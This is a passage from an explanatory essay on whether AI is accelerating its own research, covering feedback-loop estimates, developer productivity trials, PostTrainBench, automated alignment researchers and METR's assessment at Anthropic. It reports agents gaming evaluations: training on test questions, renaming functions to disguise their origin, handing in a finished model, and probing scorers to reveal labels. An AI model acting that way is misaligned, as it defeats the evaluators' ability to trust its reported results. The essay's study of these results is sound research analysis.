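That is 9 percent per point, below the 15 percent the loop needs. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and writing code faster doesn't speed up all of research by the same amount, so the real gain per point is probably lower than 9 percent. But they also say the gain per point is probably rising.

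Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak also depends on the value of r. They cite one estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of development is included. With that figure and the same growth in research input, r would be about 2.1 and each point would have to add only about 7 percent, so the 9 percent from the survey would be enough.

In a research note from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, two of the co-authors call these numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

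The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), Naam uses the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself". Naam says that better data could prove this conclusion wrong, and still expects AI to progress very quickly by the standards of other technologies.

### Why both conclusions can be right

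Naam's claim and the estimates of r above 1 describe different situations, so they need not conflict. After full automation, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on the same chips. Today it also provides more AI labour, but the rest of research depends on people and experiments, which don't double.

Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to work out how much difference this makes. They estimate that one index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the AI. If a company divides its budget sensibly, 1 percent more of an input that takes up a tenth of the budget should raise research effort by about 0.1 percent. With r still at 1, their numbers imply:

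| AI labour's share of research spending | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1–0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5–1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0–2.0 |

If AI labour accounts for a tenth of research spending, the loop is five to ten times too weak, which matches Naam's range. As AI's share rises, the loop gets stronger without any change in r. We should therefore expect a weak loop today whether or not full automation would cause an explosion, so its weakness is poor evidence on that question.

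Nobody outside the companies knows AI labour's actual share of spending. It may be changing quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Even full automation would not raise AI labour's share to 100 percent, because experiments would still cost money. If experiments took half the budget, the loop would remain at or below 1.

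A feedback loop that rises above 1 may later fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model development than with others, which could speed up progress temporarily, until the other parts become the bottleneck.

Progress could also speed up only in areas where a computer can check the results, such as programming and mathematics. That would help AI research, but it might do much less for medicine or management.

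### Experiments that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill call for experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. This makes sense because more historical data of the same kind would not help much. Chips, staff and efficiency all grew together, but an experiment can change one while the others stay fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could test whether researchers can replace compute by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of each. They note that this experiment would be expensive, but say it would be cheaper with AI labour instead of human labour. A company could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

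Doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to be very informative. If labour and chips start with equal weight, the doubling raises output by about 46 percent when the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, and by 33 percent when it is 0.5. Managers can't guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Taking chips away would give a clearer answer. A team with a tenth of its usual chips would keep about 43 percent of its output if the elasticity is 2, and 18 percent if it is 0.5.

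The dispute about scale needs a different test. Researchers could measure how much recent innovations help models of several sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did for older ones. A company could also give a team a fixed number of chips for a year and ask it to find the best methods for that number. If the team's progress soon stalled, the estimates of r from years when the number of chips grew rapidly would be too high.

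Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the present strength of the loop with a randomised trial of how much an increase in AI ability raises researchers' productivity. A company could give some of its researchers the newest model and others the previous one. Unlike a survey, a trial would measure how much research people actually got done.

Some of the most useful data requires no new experiments, because AI companies already know how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI researchers, and how much compute they used to train each model. If they published those figures, others could estimate r for the companies where an explosion would start, instead of inferring it from published papers and the prices of open models.

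## Experiments in which AI systems do research

The easiest part of the loop to test is whether AI makes skilled programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which was run at METR. The 16 participants had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and contribute to. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with the early-2025 versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

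The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts also predicted that AI would reduce the time, by 39 percent according to economists and 38 percent according to machine learning researchers.

Earlier experiments had found that AI greatly reduced the time tasks took, by 56 percent in one case, but the tasks were artificial. In the experiment that found the 56 percent reduction, programmers wrote a very basic web server, and the models' training data probably included many examples of one. The METR developers already knew their own projects very well, so AI could help them less, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The models are also long out of date. The gap of 39 percentage points between what people believed and what they recorded is still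 a good reason to distrust surveys such as the one in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive.

### Losing the control group

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The new developers took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more).

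Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks from the study. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers.

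Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total time by about half, from 38 hours to about 19. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is 5 percent.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis, looked for large differences within the data and estimated a saving of 25 percent for the developer whom AI helped most. That is still modest, but the developers who relied most on AI may never have signed up for the experiment.

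Timing tasks has also become harder, because people now work on something else while an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, is running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method as "now unreliable". METR could assign each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would stop people from holding back particular tasks but would put off even more AI enthusiasts. Setting everyone the same tasks would also work, but it would make the tasks artificial again.

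The second trial would probably have produced similar results whether AI saved these developers a tenth of their time or half of it, so its likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is close to 1.

### Code that passes the tests

Researchers can do without a control group by giving tasks to an AI alone and scoring the results automatically. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of real problems from open-source projects, and an AI's solution counts as correct if the code passes a set of tests.

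In March 2026, METR's *Notes* reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions by recent AI agents that pass a coding benchmark. An agent that scores 70 percent on such a benchmark may therefore produce acceptable code only about 35 percent of the time. METR adds that agents might do better with more human feedback.

Forecasts that use time horizons also depend heavily on automatic scoring. If about half of the passing work is always unusable, AI is less useful than the scores suggest but is improving just as fast. If the unusable share grows as tasks get longer and harder to specify, AI is also improving more slowly than the scores suggest.

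### AI agents that train models

Programming is only part of AI research. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training by themselves. Each agent received a small untuned model, a target test such as school mathematics or medical advice, internet access, and ten hours on one high-end chip. The agent had to raise the model's score by any method except training on the test questions or handing in a different model. The experiment used four models and seven tests, for a total of 28 combinations.

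In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to write short programs. It collected about 200,000 training examples, but the training ran out of time after nearly six hours. It then cut the data to a tenth, trained again, fixed a missing file that stopped the model from loading, and raised the model's score from 0 to 37 percent.

These were the average scores:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
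| Untuned, with no examples in the question | 7.5% |
| Untuned, with a few worked examples in the question | 18.1% |
| Tuned by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Tuned by the companies that released the models | 51.1% |

The best agent raised the models' scores by 15.7 points, but showing the models a few worked examples raises them by 10.6 points without any training. Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 percent fairly easily this way and to find further progress much harder.

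Agents beat the companies on some narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma model to score 89 percent on a test of using software tools, while Google's own version scored 67 percent. Google had to make its version good at many things, so the comparison is fair for this test but doesn't show that the agent is better at post-training as a whole.

The scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9 percent, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2 percent within about six months. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.8 percent on a later version of the benchmark. If Rank and colleagues were right about where the easy part ends, that score is past it.

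However, the agents hardly experimented with methods. Nearly all relied on supervised fine-tuning, or training on examples of good answers, and focused on choosing data and settings. PostTrainBench therefore mostly shows how well AI can apply known methods.

Some agents also cheated. Opus 4.6 broke the rules in 12 of its 84 runs, mostly by training on test questions, and in one case it renamed functions, which disguised their origin. Kimi K2.5 failed to train one model and handed in the company's finished version instead. When Rank and colleagues caught cheating, they gave the run the untuned model's score, but their detector was itself an AI model and may have missed some cases.

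### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested agents on more open-ended problems in alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one that makes mistakes. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that a method closes:

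gap closed = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23 percent of the performance gap between a weak teacher and a student trained on correct answers. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings, and closed 97 percent of the gap. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student trained on correct answers is right 80 percent of the time, closing 23 percent of the gap gives a student that is right 64.6 percent of the time, and closing 97 percent gives one that is right 79.4 percent of the time. The copies worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

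The result is impressive, but the agents had several advantages. They used far more working time than the two people, and they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest, or by changing one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the methods work elsewhere, which is a better check. They tried two of them on mathematics and programming. One worked on both, while the other failed on programming. They then applied one of the agents' leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's full-scale training systems. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they didn't adapt the method well enough. Still, a method that works on a model with 4 billion parameters but not on a commercial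 model doesn't speed up the development of commercial models.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to mitigate, including deception, made-up facts and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). Five agents worked on each problem for up to two days, and each method they proposed got about half an hour of training on one chip. The share of the gap to a perfect score that the best methods closed ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

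These methods generalized better. All ten beat the untrained model on a test that the agents never saw, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of the attempts, and none of it produced a winning method.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't test their ideas and improve them, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and kept the best. Chen and colleagues therefore reject a direct comparison between the researchers and the agents.

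Picking the best of many attempts also inflates the winner's score. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the top scorer would look about 8 points better than it was.

The agents' main advantage was the number of ideas they could try. They cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Starting them from a human idea made no difference on average. In the earlier study, agents did better when people gave each of them a different direction, because otherwise they converged on a few popular approaches. The newer agents all began by reading a survey of earlier methods, which may also have kept them from converging.

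### Judging ideas before testing them

Testing every method is practical when each experiment takes half an hour. If each of those 150 methods had needed a three-month training run, testing them one after another would have taken more than 37 years. The more time and compute each experiment takes, the more a researcher gains from knowing which ones to skip, so an AI's judgement matters most when chips are scarce.

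*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77 percent. To reach that level of agreement, they had the researchers discuss their disagreements and kept only the judgements made with strong confidence.

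With only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would get 60 percent or more right about once in 25 attempts, so it isn't clear that even the best model did better than guessing. It does seem clear that the models did worse than people. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the human judges nor the model could form a considered opinion, because the judges spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model had little room to think and no web search.

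A more basic problem is that TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who can be wrong about what will work. Chan and colleagues cite another test in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. That ability is closer to what a takeoff would need. They also report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. AI judgement in research is evidently too uneven for a single score to capture.

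According to Chan and colleagues, an automated pipeline published in *Nature* in March 2026 produced research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine learning conference. This suggests that AI can complete each stage of a small project at least once. However, workshops generally have lower standards than the conferences that host them, and one accepted paper doesn't show how often the pipeline produces good work.

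AI does better when a computer can score the result, as in most of the successes described here and in AI's proofs of famous theorems, but someone still has to decide what to score.

### One improvement or many generations

In all of these experiments, an AI improves something, and then the experiment ends. In a closed loop, the improved system would do the next round of research, and the system it produced would do the round after that.

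The first round of such a loop can't show whether later gains would grow or fade, because the first gain can be the same in both cases.

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) came within one step of a self-improvement loop. They collected 281 small training problems, recorded frontier models working on them, and used 324 good sessions to teach a smaller open model how to do post-training. Its score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 under the same conditions.

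Developers can therefore train a model to do AI research, as they can with programming or mathematics. But the new model learned this skill from other companies' models and then practised it on smaller models. Gao and colleagues note that they did not have it train a better successor.

Chen and colleagues ran an experiment closer to what a company would do. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65 percent of the gap to perfect behaviour on the ten alignment problems. The version that Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, had closed 72 percent. A model can evidently do useful work on its own successor. But the process would reinforce itself only if the successor also became better at research, and there is no reason to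 think that training it to behave better had that effect.

Other systems do modify themselves, usually by changing the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory. The best-known example is the Darwin-Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that rewrites its own code. Rank and colleagues credit it with demonstrating recursive self-improvement. Self-Harness looks for weaknesses in its own harness, proposes changes and keeps those that pass a set of tests. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to make improvements, as Yudkowsky's argument about rewriting the improver requires.

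A better harness can make a large difference. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 percent with OpenAI's own harness and 7.7 percent with an open-source one, barely above the score of an untuned model. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 17 percent with either. Once a harness lets a model use most of its ability, further changes to the harness help little unless the model improves too. The gains from an AI system modifying its own harness should therefore level off, much as an optimising compiler's do after it has optimised itself.

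Agents that don't change themselves also stop making progress. On PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5 stopped improving its models after about five of the ten hours, and when Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often quit before the tenth. This is weak evidence about a closed loop, in which agents improve themselves, because the agent was no better at research in the fifth hour than in the first.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, keeps the versions that score best, and repeats. It has found new algorithms and improved AI training and chips, so its discoveries help the kind of system it runs on. The strength of this feedback loop depends on the size of the gains. If a discovery makes training 1 percent cheaper, the savings pay for about 1 percent more experiments, which would have to produce another improvement of about the same size to keep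 the loop going.

### An experiment that would measure r

Experiments with automated researchers can measure the returns to research effort directly, because the number of researchers and their working hours are easy to control. The NanoGPT speedrun is a suitable existing task. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed performance as quickly as possible, so the training time directly measures algorithmic efficiency. Rank and colleagues mention a 2025 test in which the best agents, even with hints, recovered only 46 percent of the speed-up that people had achieved, which left later agents plenty of room to improve.

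Several teams of agents could work on such a task for different numbers of hours, with the same chips. Suppose the earlier research on it amounts to 1,000 agent-hours and that agents never duplicate each other's work. The gains in efficiency would then be:

| Extra agent-hours | Doublings of total research | Gain if r = 0.8 | Gain if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.7 times | 2.3 times |
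| 3,000 | 2 | 3.0 times | 5.3 times |
| 7,000 | 3 | 5.3 times | 12.1 times |

Chance could easily obscure the difference between an r of 0.8 and an r of 1.2 after one doubling, but the difference would be hard to miss after three. At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid, the longest run would cost about $154,000, which is trivial for a leading AI company. The experiment would need several runs of each length and a final test that the agents could not query during their work. It should also compare eight agents working for a month with one agent working for eight months, to measure how much effort agents waste by working in parallel.

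Testing the feedback loop itself requires a second experiment. In one group, each model would train its own successor, for at least five rounds. In a control group, the original model would do the research in every round, with the same chips and the same amount of time. Both groups would probably make progress, because each round builds on the last. The feedback is real if the first group pulls ahead, and it is strong enough to accelerate progress if that group's doublings take less and less time.

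The main weakness of both experiments is that r may be different for large models. A company could check by repeating them at two or three model sizes. If r fell as the models grew, that would be evidence against a software intelligence explosion, even if the small models had improved themselves very quickly.

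## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies and outside them

AI companies already use each new model to help build the next one, which is a version of the loop that those experiments did not complete. The companies also keep records of how quickly their models improve, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let outsiders examine its records.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took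 no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released, and the dates when most employees got access to them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that those dates are useful because a model can help with research inside the company while the public still knows only the previous generation. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

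Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. The published numbers vary a good deal:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
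| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Anthropic made about 1.9 times as much progress in a year as it would have at the old pace. That is a large increase, but far smaller than a fast takeoff would involve.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

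*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. Some bottlenecks also become visible only after everything else has sped up.

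The redactions are the assessment's main weakness. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore read the method used to measure the 1.9 figure, but they have only the opinion of well-informed people for the 80 percent figure.

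### How the index works

The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed. Indexes of this kind give each model an ability θ and each test question a difficulty b. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematics tests:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

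The number a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a model 2 units above that succeeds 88 percent of the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so two models' scores can be compared even if they took different tests.

Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few tests link the internal scores to the public ones, so the two can't be compared directly. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores over time and comparing their slopes.

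Nobody knows how much harder some test problems are than others. Suppose last year's model solved the easier half of a set of problems, and this year's model also solves half of the rest. The harder the remaining problems were compared with the first half, the more ability the new model has gained. Chalmers ran into the same issue with scales of intelligence. In METR's analysis, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumption about difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so I would give more weight to the wider range.

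The starting period could also make Anthropic's later pace look more impressive than it is, because the company made relatively slow progress for a while before late 2025. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation, since Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its progress. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

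### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic's own figures are much larger. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and code and other work contribute equally to the result, then:

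researcher's total output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

The estimated rise in total output hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of thinking. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for thinking, and total output rises 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, researchers will have moved their time towards coding, so a speed-up of about 4.8 times is enough, and total output rises 2.9-fold.

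AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines (interval 1.2 to 2.6) when they could use AI. People also ask AI for things they wouldn't have bothered to write without it, such as an interactive diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive, but others at METR disagree.

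Two more steps separate productive researchers from faster AI progress. Research also needs chips for experiments, and Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55. Then, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, better software is only one source of progress, because companies also train on more compute. If software used to supply half of all progress and the other half has not sped up, the chain looks like this:

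| | Code as counted | Code corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Code per person | 8 times | 4.4 times |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Pace of software research | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| Pace of AI progress overall | 1.4 times | 1.25 times |

Code output could therefore rise eightfold while AI progress speeds up by about a quarter. These figures describe the spring and assume that AI speeds up only coding. METR's figure of 2 doesn't contradict them, because Anthropic's staff had better models by October.

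Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. That would require software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra estimates that labour would need to be around ten times faster today. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

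Cotra finds the agreement striking, but the estimates behind it are rough. The calculation allows anything from 4 to well above 10, the staff voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had earlier argued that even a fourfold speed-up across all activities was very unlikely. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. The survey had a small sample and counted a missing answer as a no.

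The wording of a survey can also change the result. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. When asked to compare dates, they gave estimates of the gain in value that rose steadily, with no sign of runaway growth: 1.3 times in March 2025, 2 times a year later, and an expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

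### Other numbers from the companies

Some of the companies' most dramatic figures describe one part of AI development. Tom's Hardware reports an internal Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Code that can run 52 times faster must have been quite slow at the start, and experts have already spent years improving a company's real training code.

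Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system sped up one important operation in the training of Gemini by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 had run the training of a small helper model, and that the improvements let its systems produce over 15 percent more text with the same amount of computing. Gains of this size are valuable, and a company can combine many of them, but each is much smaller than a doubling.

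In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. On the first measure, the share of work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

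The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the first quarter of the work is presumably the easiest to hand over, so the rest may take longer than he projects. OpenAI reported that its internal coding systems' compute use had grown 100-fold in six months. That figure measures the AI labour going into research, which a company can increase much faster than it increases the results.

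### Time horizons and public benchmarks

Outsiders can test any model once it is public. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has an AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Understanding AI lists these values:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
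|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling every 6.3 months, and 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.4 months. Their growth rate therefore also roughly doubled, a year before the period in which METR found a doubling at Anthropic.

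The newest models are approaching the limit of what the current tasks can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and Opus 4.6 was already close to that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure. The data are therefore becoming less reliable just as a real acceleration would become visible.

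In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in its own index, the time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and a programming test called WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each and checked how well each curve predicted results up to six months ahead. Progress on the first three measures had clearly sped up. Two straight lines described it best, one for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

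WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies have not trained their models for such conditions. The result is weak evidence because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. But it is what we'd expect if progress had sped up mainly on the kinds of problems companies train for.

People developed reasoning models, so this earlier acceleration is also a reason to interpret the later one cautiously. A better training method can double the pace of progress without a feedback loop.

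### Whether discoveries have accelerated

If AI is making research faster, discoveries ought to arrive faster too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compared public records in three areas, looking for a change of slope around January 2026. Some of the results are:

| Area | Record | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Flaws reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | 6 in all of 2025, 39 by 5 August 2026 |
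| Security | Flaws reported in the Firefox browser | 210 in all of 2025, 342 by 4 August 2026 |
| Mathematics | New papers in combinatorics | 377 in January 2026, 743 in July |
| Optimisation | Strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no change |
| Optimisation | Speed of Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems | Yearly gains of 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent |

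Reports of security flaws have risen sharply, though many of the newly reported flaws are minor. In one database, the number of reported flaws grew by 45 percent in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers had exploited grew by 10 percent. Attackers often exploit a flaw months after it is reported, so the gap may narrow.

METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but had trouble measuring the acceleration because twice as many papers need not contain twice as many good ideas. In 2026, AI helped to solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial functions. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude refuted it in three or more dimensions with a counterexample. METR regards the three solutions as weak evidence of acceleration.

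METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven series on optimisation, the area most like the work of making AI more efficient. The series closest to AI research is the NanoGPT speedrun. AI had made five credited contributions to it by August, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total improvement. Progress on the speedrun did pick up in September 2025, after eight quiet months, and some of that may be due to uncredited AI help.

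This is the best public evidence against a strong feedback loop, and METR found it puzzling given how often companies announce such improvements. One explanation is that AI companies keep their best methods secret. They may also hold back their tools. Anthropic, for example, deliberately limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with developing leading language models. Public contests could therefore show no acceleration while research inside the companies sped up. But this doesn't explain why no gain in Stockfish's strength came from AI, since Anthropic had no reason to stop Claude from improving a chess program.

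METR suggests that money might explain some of the difference, since companies have spent heavily on finding security flaws. If so, the flat series could start rising as soon as someone pays for a serious attempt.

### Naam's objection and the November figures

On 27 September 2026, about six weeks before METR published, Naam argued that the data showed no runaway acceleration. Naam also argued that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain it.

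Naam's reading was reasonable at the time, since he could not have known about the unreleased models. Someone looking only at public models could draw a line with one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and the same slope before and after. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out, because they kept improving at the faster rate after the jump. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

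The November figures therefore count against the claim that nothing has sped up. They do less damage to Naam's main conclusion, that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If k is the strength of the loop, and k stays below 1, feedback eventually multiplies the pace of progress by:

1 / (1 − k)

Naam estimates k at 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise the pace of progress by only 11 to 25 percent. METR's central figures imply a k of 0.4. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so feedback would have multiplied it by 2/1.2, or 1.67. With the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and 60 percent of the increase due to AI, k is 0.17, which is within Naam's range.

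None of these values is above 1, but the formula assumes that the effect of the feedback has settled. If k were above 1, the effect would never settle, and progress would double in speed and then become much faster still. The formula would also give too high a k if a sudden improvement in AI tools caused a temporary burst. METR's estimate is therefore decent evidence that the feedback loop is stronger than Naam thought, but poor evidence about whether k is above 1.

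Cotra and Naam both expect ideas to get harder to find, so the benefit from AI has to keep growing just to hold the pace of progress at its new level. Cotra expects AI to improve quickly enough to keep raising that pace. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### Other explanations for the doubling

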